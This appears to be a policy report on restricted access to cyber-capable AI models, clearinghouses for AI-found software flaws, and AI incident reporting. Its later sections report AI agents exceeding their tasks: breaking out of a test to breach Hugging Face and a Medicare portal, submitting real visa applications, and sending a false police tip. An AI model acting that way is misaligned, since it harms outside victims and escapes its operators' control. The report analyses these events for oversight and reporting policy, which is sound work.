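Chatham House sees two options for middle powers. A country can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in exchange for better access. Or it can coordinate with other middle powers by sharing information about threats, preparing joint response teams and bargaining with developers as a bloc. The bloc's bargaining power would come from developers' need for customers who trust them and for a stable world to sell in.

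On 3 June, Chatham House warned that alignment with the United States would not guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days later, the directive cut off America's closest allies along with everyone else. The case for coordination is less tested. The EU did obtain offers, which suggests that a large market has some influence on developers, but no bloc of customers could have made Anthropic defy its own government.

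Some governments want to build "sovereign AI", meaning national capability that no foreign power can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was a US ally.

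Unlike a navigation system, a frontier model does not stay useful for years after it is built, because the cost of training one at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A country that could just afford to match the leaders today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to do so in three years. Two countries also control about 90% of the computing power that developers use for such systems.

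Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most states not to try to train rival frontier models. They recommend that states instead negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own country, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool resources with neighbours, and spend on people and basic security. Guarantees are the weakest of these measures, since a developer cannot promise that its government will not block access.

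Britain trains no frontier models, but its recent experience suggests how much a country can gain from access to them. In a series of internal events, government teams used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, which they then fixed. They still needed domestic expertise to run the searches and check the findings.

### Does restricted release concentrate power?

The Stimson Center makes the fullest case against restricting access. It argues that a few companies and American agencies now decide who can defend themselves with the best tools, and that each round of limits makes this seem more normal. It also argues that restricting access distracts governments from making networks harder to attack. The administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

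Plenty of events in 2026 support the point about control. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security vendors with access may be able to build products that their competitors cannot match, so a developer's choice of partners can shape a market. The June directive showed that officials could withdraw a model from every user within hours.

The point about budgets is weaker, because a government could restrict the models and fund better defences at the same time. Vetting users costs the Treasury very little, and Glasswing did not require cuts to CISA.

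Small operators have the strongest complaint, because they face the same attackers as large companies with fewer people and no place in the early programmes. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told CNN, in an interview carried by Scripps News, that small and medium-sized businesses that have spent too little on security would be "like sitting ducks".

The argument against wide release of the strongest models is that it would help attackers before it helped the organisations they target. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. An unprotected clinic would gain little from getting a model on the same day as a criminal gang, because only the gang has people ready to use it. The clinic may gain more if Microsoft gets the model first and uses it to fix Windows,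 because the clinic would receive the patch without needing access to the model.

Admitting everyone who asks would also defeat the purpose of vetting. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved user in a thousand turns out to be hostile or loses control of their account. The chance of at least one such case is about 5% among Glasswing's 50 or so original partners and 18% among 200. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need these capabilities, and among 100,000 users a developer should expect about 100 bad cases. Even a much lower rate would probably produce some at that scale.

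Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a partial solution that the company introduced in August. Its Claude Security product began using Mythos 5 to scan customers' code, and security firms started building the model into their own tools. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

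This suits small operators better than a place in Glasswing would, because it requires less of them. But Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, and a hospital buys most of its software from others. The product was also available only on the company's plans for large organisations. Hospitals will depend mainly on their suppliers, and on whether security firms sell the new tools at prices hospitals can afford.

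The criticism is a strong objection to restrictions with no end date, secret membership lists and decisions that nobody can appeal. On balance, it does not rule out a restriction that lasts a few months. Even the Stimson Center allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Published entry rules, like those Anthropic adopted in October, address part of the criticism, and an independent body to choose the users would address more of it. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually take over this kind of work, but the company still runs the vetting.

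### When open-weight models catch up

Restricting a model stops protecting anyone once attackers can download an equally capable one. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only a few months on cyber tasks. When an open-weight model of that class is released, the defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI turned away will be able to use it without anyone's permission, but attackers will get it at the same time.

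Developers have responded by moving the restriction to newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by late November the company was offering Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, at about a third of the price it had set for Mythos Preview. Each new model renews the partners' head start, and the longer others wait, the more membership is worth.

Countries that fear another directive can get some protection from open models, because nobody can withdraw a copy already running on a country's own computers. This protection covers only models already published. The strongest open models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future ones, perhaps after somebody used a Chinese model against Chinese interests.

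Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect American security agencies to press for a ban on dangerous open models developed by American firms, or even on those run on American servers. Such a ban could delay an American release, but it would not recover copies that attackers already had, and it would take the same tools away from defenders who obey the law. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would rather have CAISI prepare tests for open models in advance, assuming that users will strip out the safeguards. Otherwise, a ban may be the only response officials have ready when a dangerous model appears.

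## How do flaws found by AI get fixed?

Early access to a strong model protects people only once somebody has fixed the flaws it finds, and a fix usually passes through several organisations. One example is a bug in the Linux kernel that became public in autumn 2026. The kernel is the core of Linux, an open-source operating system that runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the bug, which attackers could trigger over the network without logging in. According to the technology site Hackaday, the bug dated back to kernel version 4.4, released in 2016, and the fix changed four lines of code.

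### From report to installed patch

A bug report helps a program's maintainers only if the flaw is real, so somebody has to validate it. Anthropic says its Claude model wrote a working demonstration of Ge's bug, but many reports to other projects had no such support. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying for bug reports in January because so many were worthless AI output. He has since come to see the value of AI tools for finding flaws, but people still have to check the results. In one early run of an OpenAI scan, the company's agents claimed 200 successful attacks. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to test, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux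 root exploits* (2026).

Maintainers may also receive several reports of the same flaw. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The kernel's maintainers received two or three reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day in 2026, TechSpot reports. Nobody can spot a duplicate without seeing the other reports, which is the best argument for a clearinghouse, a body that collects and checks reports, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and coordinates patches.

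Somebody then has to decide which flaws to fix first. Ge's bug was easy to rank because it scored 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, but most flaws are less urgent. Sultan (2026) used a language model to sort 481 kernel flaws that had entered the public catalogue by 24 July, and found no industry-wide emergency among them (*Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*). A machine-written ranking is weak evidence by itself, but TechSpot also describes most listed kernel flaws as minor or confined to obsolete parts. Maintainers dealt with dozens of the flaws in obsolete parts this year by deleting the old code.

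Many organisations do not have time to rank the flaws they are told about. The security firm ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings without fully checking them (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 15 November 2026).

The maintainers or the person who reports a flaw may write the patch, and AI models now draft many patches. A maintainer still has to check that the patch does not break anything else. By mid-October, the Linux kernel's maintainers had fixed Ge's bug in the versions they support. That did not yet help most users, who get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat. Both still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October.

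During those two weeks, anyone could read the published fix and work out what it repaired. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and saw signs that somebody was already looking for them. Distributors can prepare earlier if they learn of a flaw under embargo, an agreement to keep it quiet until the patch is ready. But embargoes have no legal force, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported at least two broken embargoes in one week of October. In one case, a batch of kernel bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

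Whoever runs the machine has to install the patch, which is often the slowest step. ENISA surveyed EU firms that manage IT services and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. OpenAI and Cisco have released a free tool, Shirudo, that blocks the behaviour a Linux flaw depends on, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 29 November. It requires no restart, which helps a hospital or factory that cannot stop its machines, but the flaw remains until the owner installs the patch.

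### A backlog in the Linux kernel

In mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to scan the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The system drafted a patch for each, and the run cost $1.2 million. Help Net Security gives a fuller count.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws the system could reproduce | 1,724 |
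| Distinct flaws giving full control | 948 |
| Patched by the maintainers after ten days | 61 |
| Patches staged but not yet final | 43 |
| Reported and under public discussion | 299 |

The 948 flaws cost about $1,280 each to find. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a single flaw of this kind. The cost of repair has not fallen as fast. The maintainers patched or staged fixes for 104 flaws in ten days. At that rate, 1,724 reproduced bugs would take them roughly 170 days, even with no new reports.

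That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it compares repairs of the most serious flaws with a list that also includes lesser ones. Fixing the 948 serious flaws at the same speed would take about 91 days, or about 155 days if only the 61 finished patches are counted.

The sources also disagree about what the maintainers had repaired. Help Net Security counts the 104 among OpenAI's 948, as does *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Hackaday reports that other contributors patched more than 100 different bugs while the scan was running. If so, OpenAI's flaws added to the maintainers' existing work, and the 91-day estimate assumes they set everything else aside. On either account, the headline claim that OpenAI "patched" nearly 1,000 flaws is wrong, because OpenAI drafted patches and the maintainers still had to accept most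 of them.

New reports could make the backlog take much longer to clear. If five new serious flaws arrived each day, about half of the maintainers' repairs would only offset the new arrivals, and clearing the backlog would take almost six months. If ten arrived each day, the backlog would hardly shrink. The real inflow of serious flaws is probably lower, since many of the five to ten daily reports are duplicates or minor.

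There is also some reason for optimism, because kernel developers can fix more than ten flaws a day. They normally list a flaw in the public catalogue only after fixing it, so July's 481 listings imply about 20 fixes a day. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 flaws per release, up from about 500 a few years ago.

In these sums, every repair takes the same amount of work. But a draft patch could save a maintainer days or waste them, depending on its quality. OpenAI's security researchers review each patch before sending it, and Hackaday's writer thinks the patches look reasonable. The sums also leave out what happens after the maintainers accept a patch. Ge's bug shows that users may then wait weeks for the fix.

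### Gold Eagle

The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in response to the growing number of reports. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the director of the NSA (for the Secretary of War) and the head of CISA, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains. The White House announced the launch on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

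The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Department of War, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle needed no new law because CISA already had broad authority to receive reports of flaws that affect critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle relied on "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it received no new funding either.

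In the process CISA described in August, Gold Eagle's software takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then open a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. VINCE is an online platform where coordinators, the person reporting a flaw and the affected software makers can work on a case together. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the aim is for all of them to disclose a flaw at the same time, so that users learn of it when they can do something about it.

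VINCE is older than Gold Eagle. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that handles vulnerability reports, released it in May 2020. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to move its cases to a successor, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and to require VINCE-NT for all reports to the agency after 17 November. At the end of November the form still had the heading "VINCE-NT Launching Soon", so it is unclear whether the move happened on time.

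The White House did not name the companies and open-source groups taking part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Anthropic as a likely participant, and a senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use Mythos and other closed models to find flaws. The White House said that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports, but it did not say how many reports had been handled or how many patches had been issued. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, urged officials to "establish a baseline now". Without one, an increase in patches next year could just mean that models had found more flaws.

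### What experts doubt about it

Moussouris sees "real value" in a clearinghouse that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that it can only coordinate scanning by organisations that join, and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. She thinks a more realistic gain would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that anyone will report to Gold Eagle first, though he can imagine people turning to it when a flaw needs national coordination.

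Gold Eagle also cannot order anyone to repair a flaw. This hardly matters for volunteer maintainers, who are usually short of time rather than unwilling. It matters more when a commercial supplier neglects a serious flaw or an operator leaves a patch uninstalled. The clearinghouse can still help them decide what to fix first. Intelligence agencies may know which industries hostile states are targeting, so officials could tell a water company which patch to install first, or how to shield a machine that cannot be patched. Lorenc calls this kind of advice "a really important role for the government".

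The government has more power over its own networks, because CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA followed the executive order with a directive that has those agencies focus on the flaws most likely to cause harm.

Moussouris also worries that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who would otherwise have to steal them from more than a thousand projects and companies. Suppose 1,000 projects each hold one unpatched flaw and face a 1% chance of a break-in each year. Attackers would obtain ten flaws in an average year. If one store with the same 1% risk held all 1,000, the average would still be ten, but attackers would get either none or all of them. Maintainers might patch ten leaked flaws in a few days, but they could not patch 1,000 that quickly.

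A central store can afford better protection than a volunteer project, but it also attracts more capable attackers. Spreading the reports around doesn't guarantee secrecy either, as October's broken embargoes showed. A central store seems worth the risk for flaws that affect many organisations, if it holds few technical details and deletes them after the flaw is fixed. It is harder to justify for a flaw in one company's product, because the reporter can tell the company directly.

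Staffing is a more immediate concern. Moussouris says CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero, of the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC, replies that automation and AI will analyse and rank the reports before they reach its staff. That should help with duplicates, but people will still have to negotiate with software makers.

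Putting the Treasury in charge makes some sense because large banks were among the first to use Mythos. But Moussouris points out that researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, says the government did not need to step in at all. Yet he also wants the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had already put in charge of warning people about flaws, so he seems to object to a new body rather than to all government involvement.

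Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 information-sharing act offers some protection, but it was due to expire less than three months after Gold Eagle launched and was later extended only to December.

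Small operators may gain the most if larger firms take part. Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared findings could help local governments that cannot search for flaws themselves. These governments would still need someone to install the patches.

### Industry's own clearinghouses

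Between May and July 2026, industry groups announced at least five schemes to deal with flaws in open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, announced one of these, Akrites, on 25 June. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Citi and JPMorganChase. They contribute engineers, expertise and money to a shared response team, which works with a project's maintainers to fix flaws before attackers learn of them.

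If an important program has no active maintainer, Akrites makes the repairs itself. This adds to what Gold Eagle offers, because a clearinghouse that only forwards reports would have nobody to send them to. Akrites was due to begin accepting reports in September, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026).

Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the founding member Endor Labs, claimed at the launch that fewer than 5% of the validated open-source flaws found in recent months had been patched. His company sells security tools, so he has an interest in the problem sounding large, but the kernel figures are close to his. The maintainers had finished patches for about 6% of OpenAI's 948 flaws after ten days, if Help Net Security's reading is correct. The Linux Foundation intends to judge Akrites by how many patches users install rather than how many it publishes,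 SecurityWeek reports. This measure is better but harder to collect, since nobody has a list of every machine that runs an open-source program.

Lightwell, a commercial service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, can fix flaws in older versions of programs. A bank, for example, may run an old version because upgrading would break other software, and the maintainers may have repaired only the newest one. Customers of the premium service can report a flaw in the version they use. Red Hat then assesses it, writes a fix for that version, agrees the change with the original project and sends the customer a signed copy to install. Red Hat says Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell.

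Lightwell has the clearest published results of these schemes, but it serves paying customers first. The early adopters were large financial firms, including Goldman Sachs, Visa and Wells Fargo. Everyone else benefits when a fix reaches the original project, but a small hospital running an old version may not get a fix that works for that version. When Akrites launched, Mehran Farimani, chief executive of Akrites member RapidFort, warned against splitting open-source software behind "proprietary walls". He did not mention Lightwell, and Red Hat is also an Akrites member.

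With so many schemes, people may again duplicate one another's work. On an Openwall mailing list (2026), Albert Veli thought that Akrites resembled the existing private list for Linux distributors and feared parallel processes. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on whom to tell and in what order, and he and others running industry schemes hope to work with Gold Eagle. Until they do, anyone who finds a serious flaw may have to tell several bodies, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

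### Fifty days to eight

The British government has a central service that looks for weaknesses in public-sector systems. In October AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it had helped cut the time taken to fix the weaknesses it identified from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He did not say which weaknesses the figure covers or whether eight days is an average, so a few dangerous weaknesses could still take longer to fix.

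| | Gold Eagle | Akrites | Lightwell | UK service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | Linux Foundation | IBM and Red Hat | UK government |
| Main task | Sort reports and coordinate repairs | Repair open-source software | Repair the versions customers use | Find weaknesses in public systems |
| Who can use it | Organisations that volunteer | Open-source projects | Customers | Public bodies |
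| Result announced | No totals at launch | No totals at launch | More than 400 flaws fixed | Repair time cut from 50 days to eight |

The British figure does not show that the UK service would outperform Gold Eagle at the same job. Repairing a known weakness may mean installing an existing patch or correcting a setting, whereas someone must write a patch for a new flaw in the Linux kernel. The government also has authority over many of the systems the service checks. The result is encouraging mainly because it concerns the last stage of the process, where the ENISA survey found delays of months.

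### Agencies that also attack networks

Dean Ball's worry about agencies hoarding flaws for their own hackers also applies to Gold Eagle. The NSA consulted on setting up the clearinghouse, and its parent department helps run it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reporting from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations.

Keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed if somebody else finds or steals it. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and hackers published the NSA's method of exploiting the flaw the next month. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals, where many machines still lacked the patch.

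The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board that includes the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it would be for intelligence or law enforcement. Members try to agree and vote if they can't, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reviews each retained flaw at least once a year.

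The charter gives civilian departments a say in the board's decisions, but most of the deliberations are secret, and the NSA provides the board's secretariat. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can also restrict what the government discloses. For example, an agency that buys a hacking tool under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to tell the affected product's maker about the flaw the tool exploits.

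AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because rivals with similar models will probably find many of the same ones. If others have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month, the flaw has a 78% chance of staying secret for a year. If the monthly chance rises to 20%, the chance of it staying secret for a year falls to 7%. An agency could respond by disclosing more flaws, since AI also makes replacements easier to find, or by using each flaw sooner, before anyone repairs it. In either case, reviewing the secret flaws once a year seems too slow.

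Officials have less opportunity to hoard flaws that outsiders report to Gold Eagle, because whoever found the flaw can also tell the software's maker. But the clearinghouse is also meant to search for flaws itself, and outsiders may never learn of one that an official decides to keep secret. The launch announcement contains no promise to disclose every flaw. A published rule against using Gold Eagle's reports or findings in attacks would address much of the concern. Intelligence agencies could still look for flaws on their own, and the equities board would review any they found.

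### Private firms in government operations

In summer 2026, a presidential memorandum blurred the line between defence and attack by ordering a programme for private firms to conduct cyber operations for the government. Approved firms may spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems, under federal control and oversight. According to Just Security, these groups can include anyone abroad who commits cybercrime against American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction.

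A group counts as a permissible target unless intelligence agencies can show clear evidence linking it to a foreign government. This avoids long delays over criminals whose sponsors are hard to identify, but a private firm could attack another state's operatives because evidence of the link was missing. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law, but hackers cannot always predict the effects of interfering with a network.

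The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. A Just Security contributor from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects the government to be open to using them and cites the Hugging Face attack as a warning. If an agent ordered to attack a real criminal group chose the wrong target, it could do more damage than OpenAI's agents did, and a foreign government might take the mistake for a deliberate American attack.

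The same essay proposes realistic testing beforehand, live monitoring, a way to shut agents down, records that nobody can alter, and a narrower list of targets. It also calls for reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits, and tougher penalties for careless firms. These measures would help with agents that go astray, but they would not settle what a firm should do with a new flaw it finds while preparing an attack. Telling the product's maker might end the operation, and a firm that also takes part in a clearinghouse would have a commercial reason to leave the flaw out of its reports.

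## What makes AI firms report incidents and threats?

When a company reports that its AI agents attacked an outsider, it has to describe its own mistake, whereas the software flaws it reports are usually someone else's. According to CNA, developers in 2026 often disclosed these attacks weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority about a particular event, while information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Firms have different reasons to avoid each, because a report mainly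 exposes the firm that makes it and a shared warning mainly helps others.

### How long developers took

In July, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August says the company found only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its own agents were probably responsible. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI later disclosed the attack to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI called the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it had found in its models, and mainly blamed an internal research model (Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026).

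The Australian government waited much longer to be told. In June an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays health benefits. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga.

In Anthropic's case, the company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It sent one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published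 a report the next day that did not name the systems affected, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | Date | Developer noticed | Developer told the victim | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim had already found it | 16 July, from the victim |
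| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | – | 84 days later | September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 72 days later | Early October | October |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | – | 8 October | 9 October |

In the police case, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and then perhaps a week or so to tell the police. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by more than two months, while a rule requiring immediate reporting would have saved only the few days after Anthropic noticed. The visa case may be similar, but it is unclear how long Anthropic knew about the applications before it told the State Department. By then, the May application was more than four months old and the August ones were between five and ten weeks old.

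Evidence can also be lost during long delays. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left to save its records of the breach when OpenAI got in touch. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, a victim that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted its records of the breach.

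Four developers disclosed roughly 30 such incidents between July and October. The article's author counts more than 80, about half of which reached an outside party. This is his own count, and he sells security services, but outsiders have reported at least one incident before the developer did. Researchers linked a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said only that it is investigating.

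### Why a firm may keep quiet

A useful incident report includes what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. The legal risk of reporting may grow, because Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill on 1 October that could make the builders and users of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack somebody.

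Reputation also affects whether firms report. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the same month that it disclosed the visa applications, so prospective investors as well as customers were reading about them. A firm that reports first may take the blame while rivals that don't report similar problems escape it. Some firms may also not know whether a strange event is serious enough to report.

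| Reason for silence | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A report could become evidence in court | Safe harbour | May excuse carelessness |
| Customers and investors may leave | Confidentiality | The public learns less |
| Quiet rivals gain an advantage | A duty on every developer | Nobody can report what they have not noticed |
| Nobody has said what counts | A shared definition | Firms may read it narrowly |

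Confidentiality needs the most care. A government office can keep the technical details of a failed safeguard private, but the victim has to know about the breach to change passwords and search for anything the agent left behind.

These remedies work better in combination. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in lawsuits and lost business if an incident became public, and there is a 30% chance that it will become public even if the developer doesn't report it. Reporting would cost $10 million and silence would cost an expected $3 million, so a firm that considers only money would not report it.

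If reporting an incident would cost a firm $10 million, and concealing it carries a 30% chance of discovery that would also cost $10 million, the expected cost of concealment is $3 million and the firm stays silent. It would still do so if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $4 million. A $5 million penalty for concealment would not be enough by itself either, because the expected cost of concealment would rise only to 0.3 × $15 million = $4.5 million. With both measures, reporting costs $4 million and concealment $4.5 million, so the firm reports. Without the safe harbour, the penalty would have to exceed about $23 million to make the firm report.

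Outside investigators can also encourage reporting by making discovery more likely. If they raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected cost of silence is $5 million, and the safe harbour is enough without a penalty. These sums leave out the extra damage a cover-up does once it is exposed, which should make real firms somewhat readier to report. They also assume that the firm knows about the incident.

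### What counts as an incident

Three US agencies offered a shared vocabulary on 16 October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They call the events in question "SI control incidents", SI being the government's term for AI. A control incident has three elements:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them.
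- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

Under existing US law, a cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks the law or security rules. The computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as the following examples suggest.

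| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications | Probably | Arguable, since it compromised no system |
| A criminal directs a model to break into a hospital | No | Yes |
| An agent tries to leave its test, and a filter stops it in time | Probably a near miss | Possibly |

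The exclusion of instructed actions also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent reads. The agencies treat what the agent does next as instructed. This classification makes sense for research into why agents depart from their instructions, but it is a poor guide to who needs a warning. The damage to a victim is the same either way, and the victim may be unable to tell whether the agent was instructed.

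"Significant" is also vague, and the agencies list severity scores among the subjects for future work. Experience with ordinary cyber incidents suggests this could take a while. Congress passed a law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

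That 2022 law would eventually require covered firms to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. Which organisations the rule covers will depend on the final text. Even if it had covered AI developers, Anthropic's 72 hours would have started only when the company noticed the police tip.

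The October practices are voluntary. National Law Review describes what they recommend after an incident:

1. The developer tells everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and shares timelines and transcripts with their response teams.
2. It meets any legal duty to report, for example to CISA or the police.
3. It voluntarily tells CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and explains why the agent acted as it did.
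4. It informs the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible" in the agencies' wording, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

The agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve the model involved and write a report afterwards. These records would help future victims, but they would also provide evidence for anyone suing the firm. A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It also notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. A cautious firm might therefore follow the technical advice but let its lawyers control what goes into the report.

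One way to reduce that tension is to vary reporting requirements by type of event. Jeanmarie, a supporter of a federal incident database quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would make reports compulsory after deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave near misses voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a system's design. The split seems sensible for AI, because a firm that faces punishment over a near miss can decide that none occurred, whereas it is harder to deny an incident that closed a hospital.

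### From demanding reports to offering protection

The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force began with a threat, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reports. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic went to the State Department, Axios reported the Force's position that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The Force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but Aydogan notes that it specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

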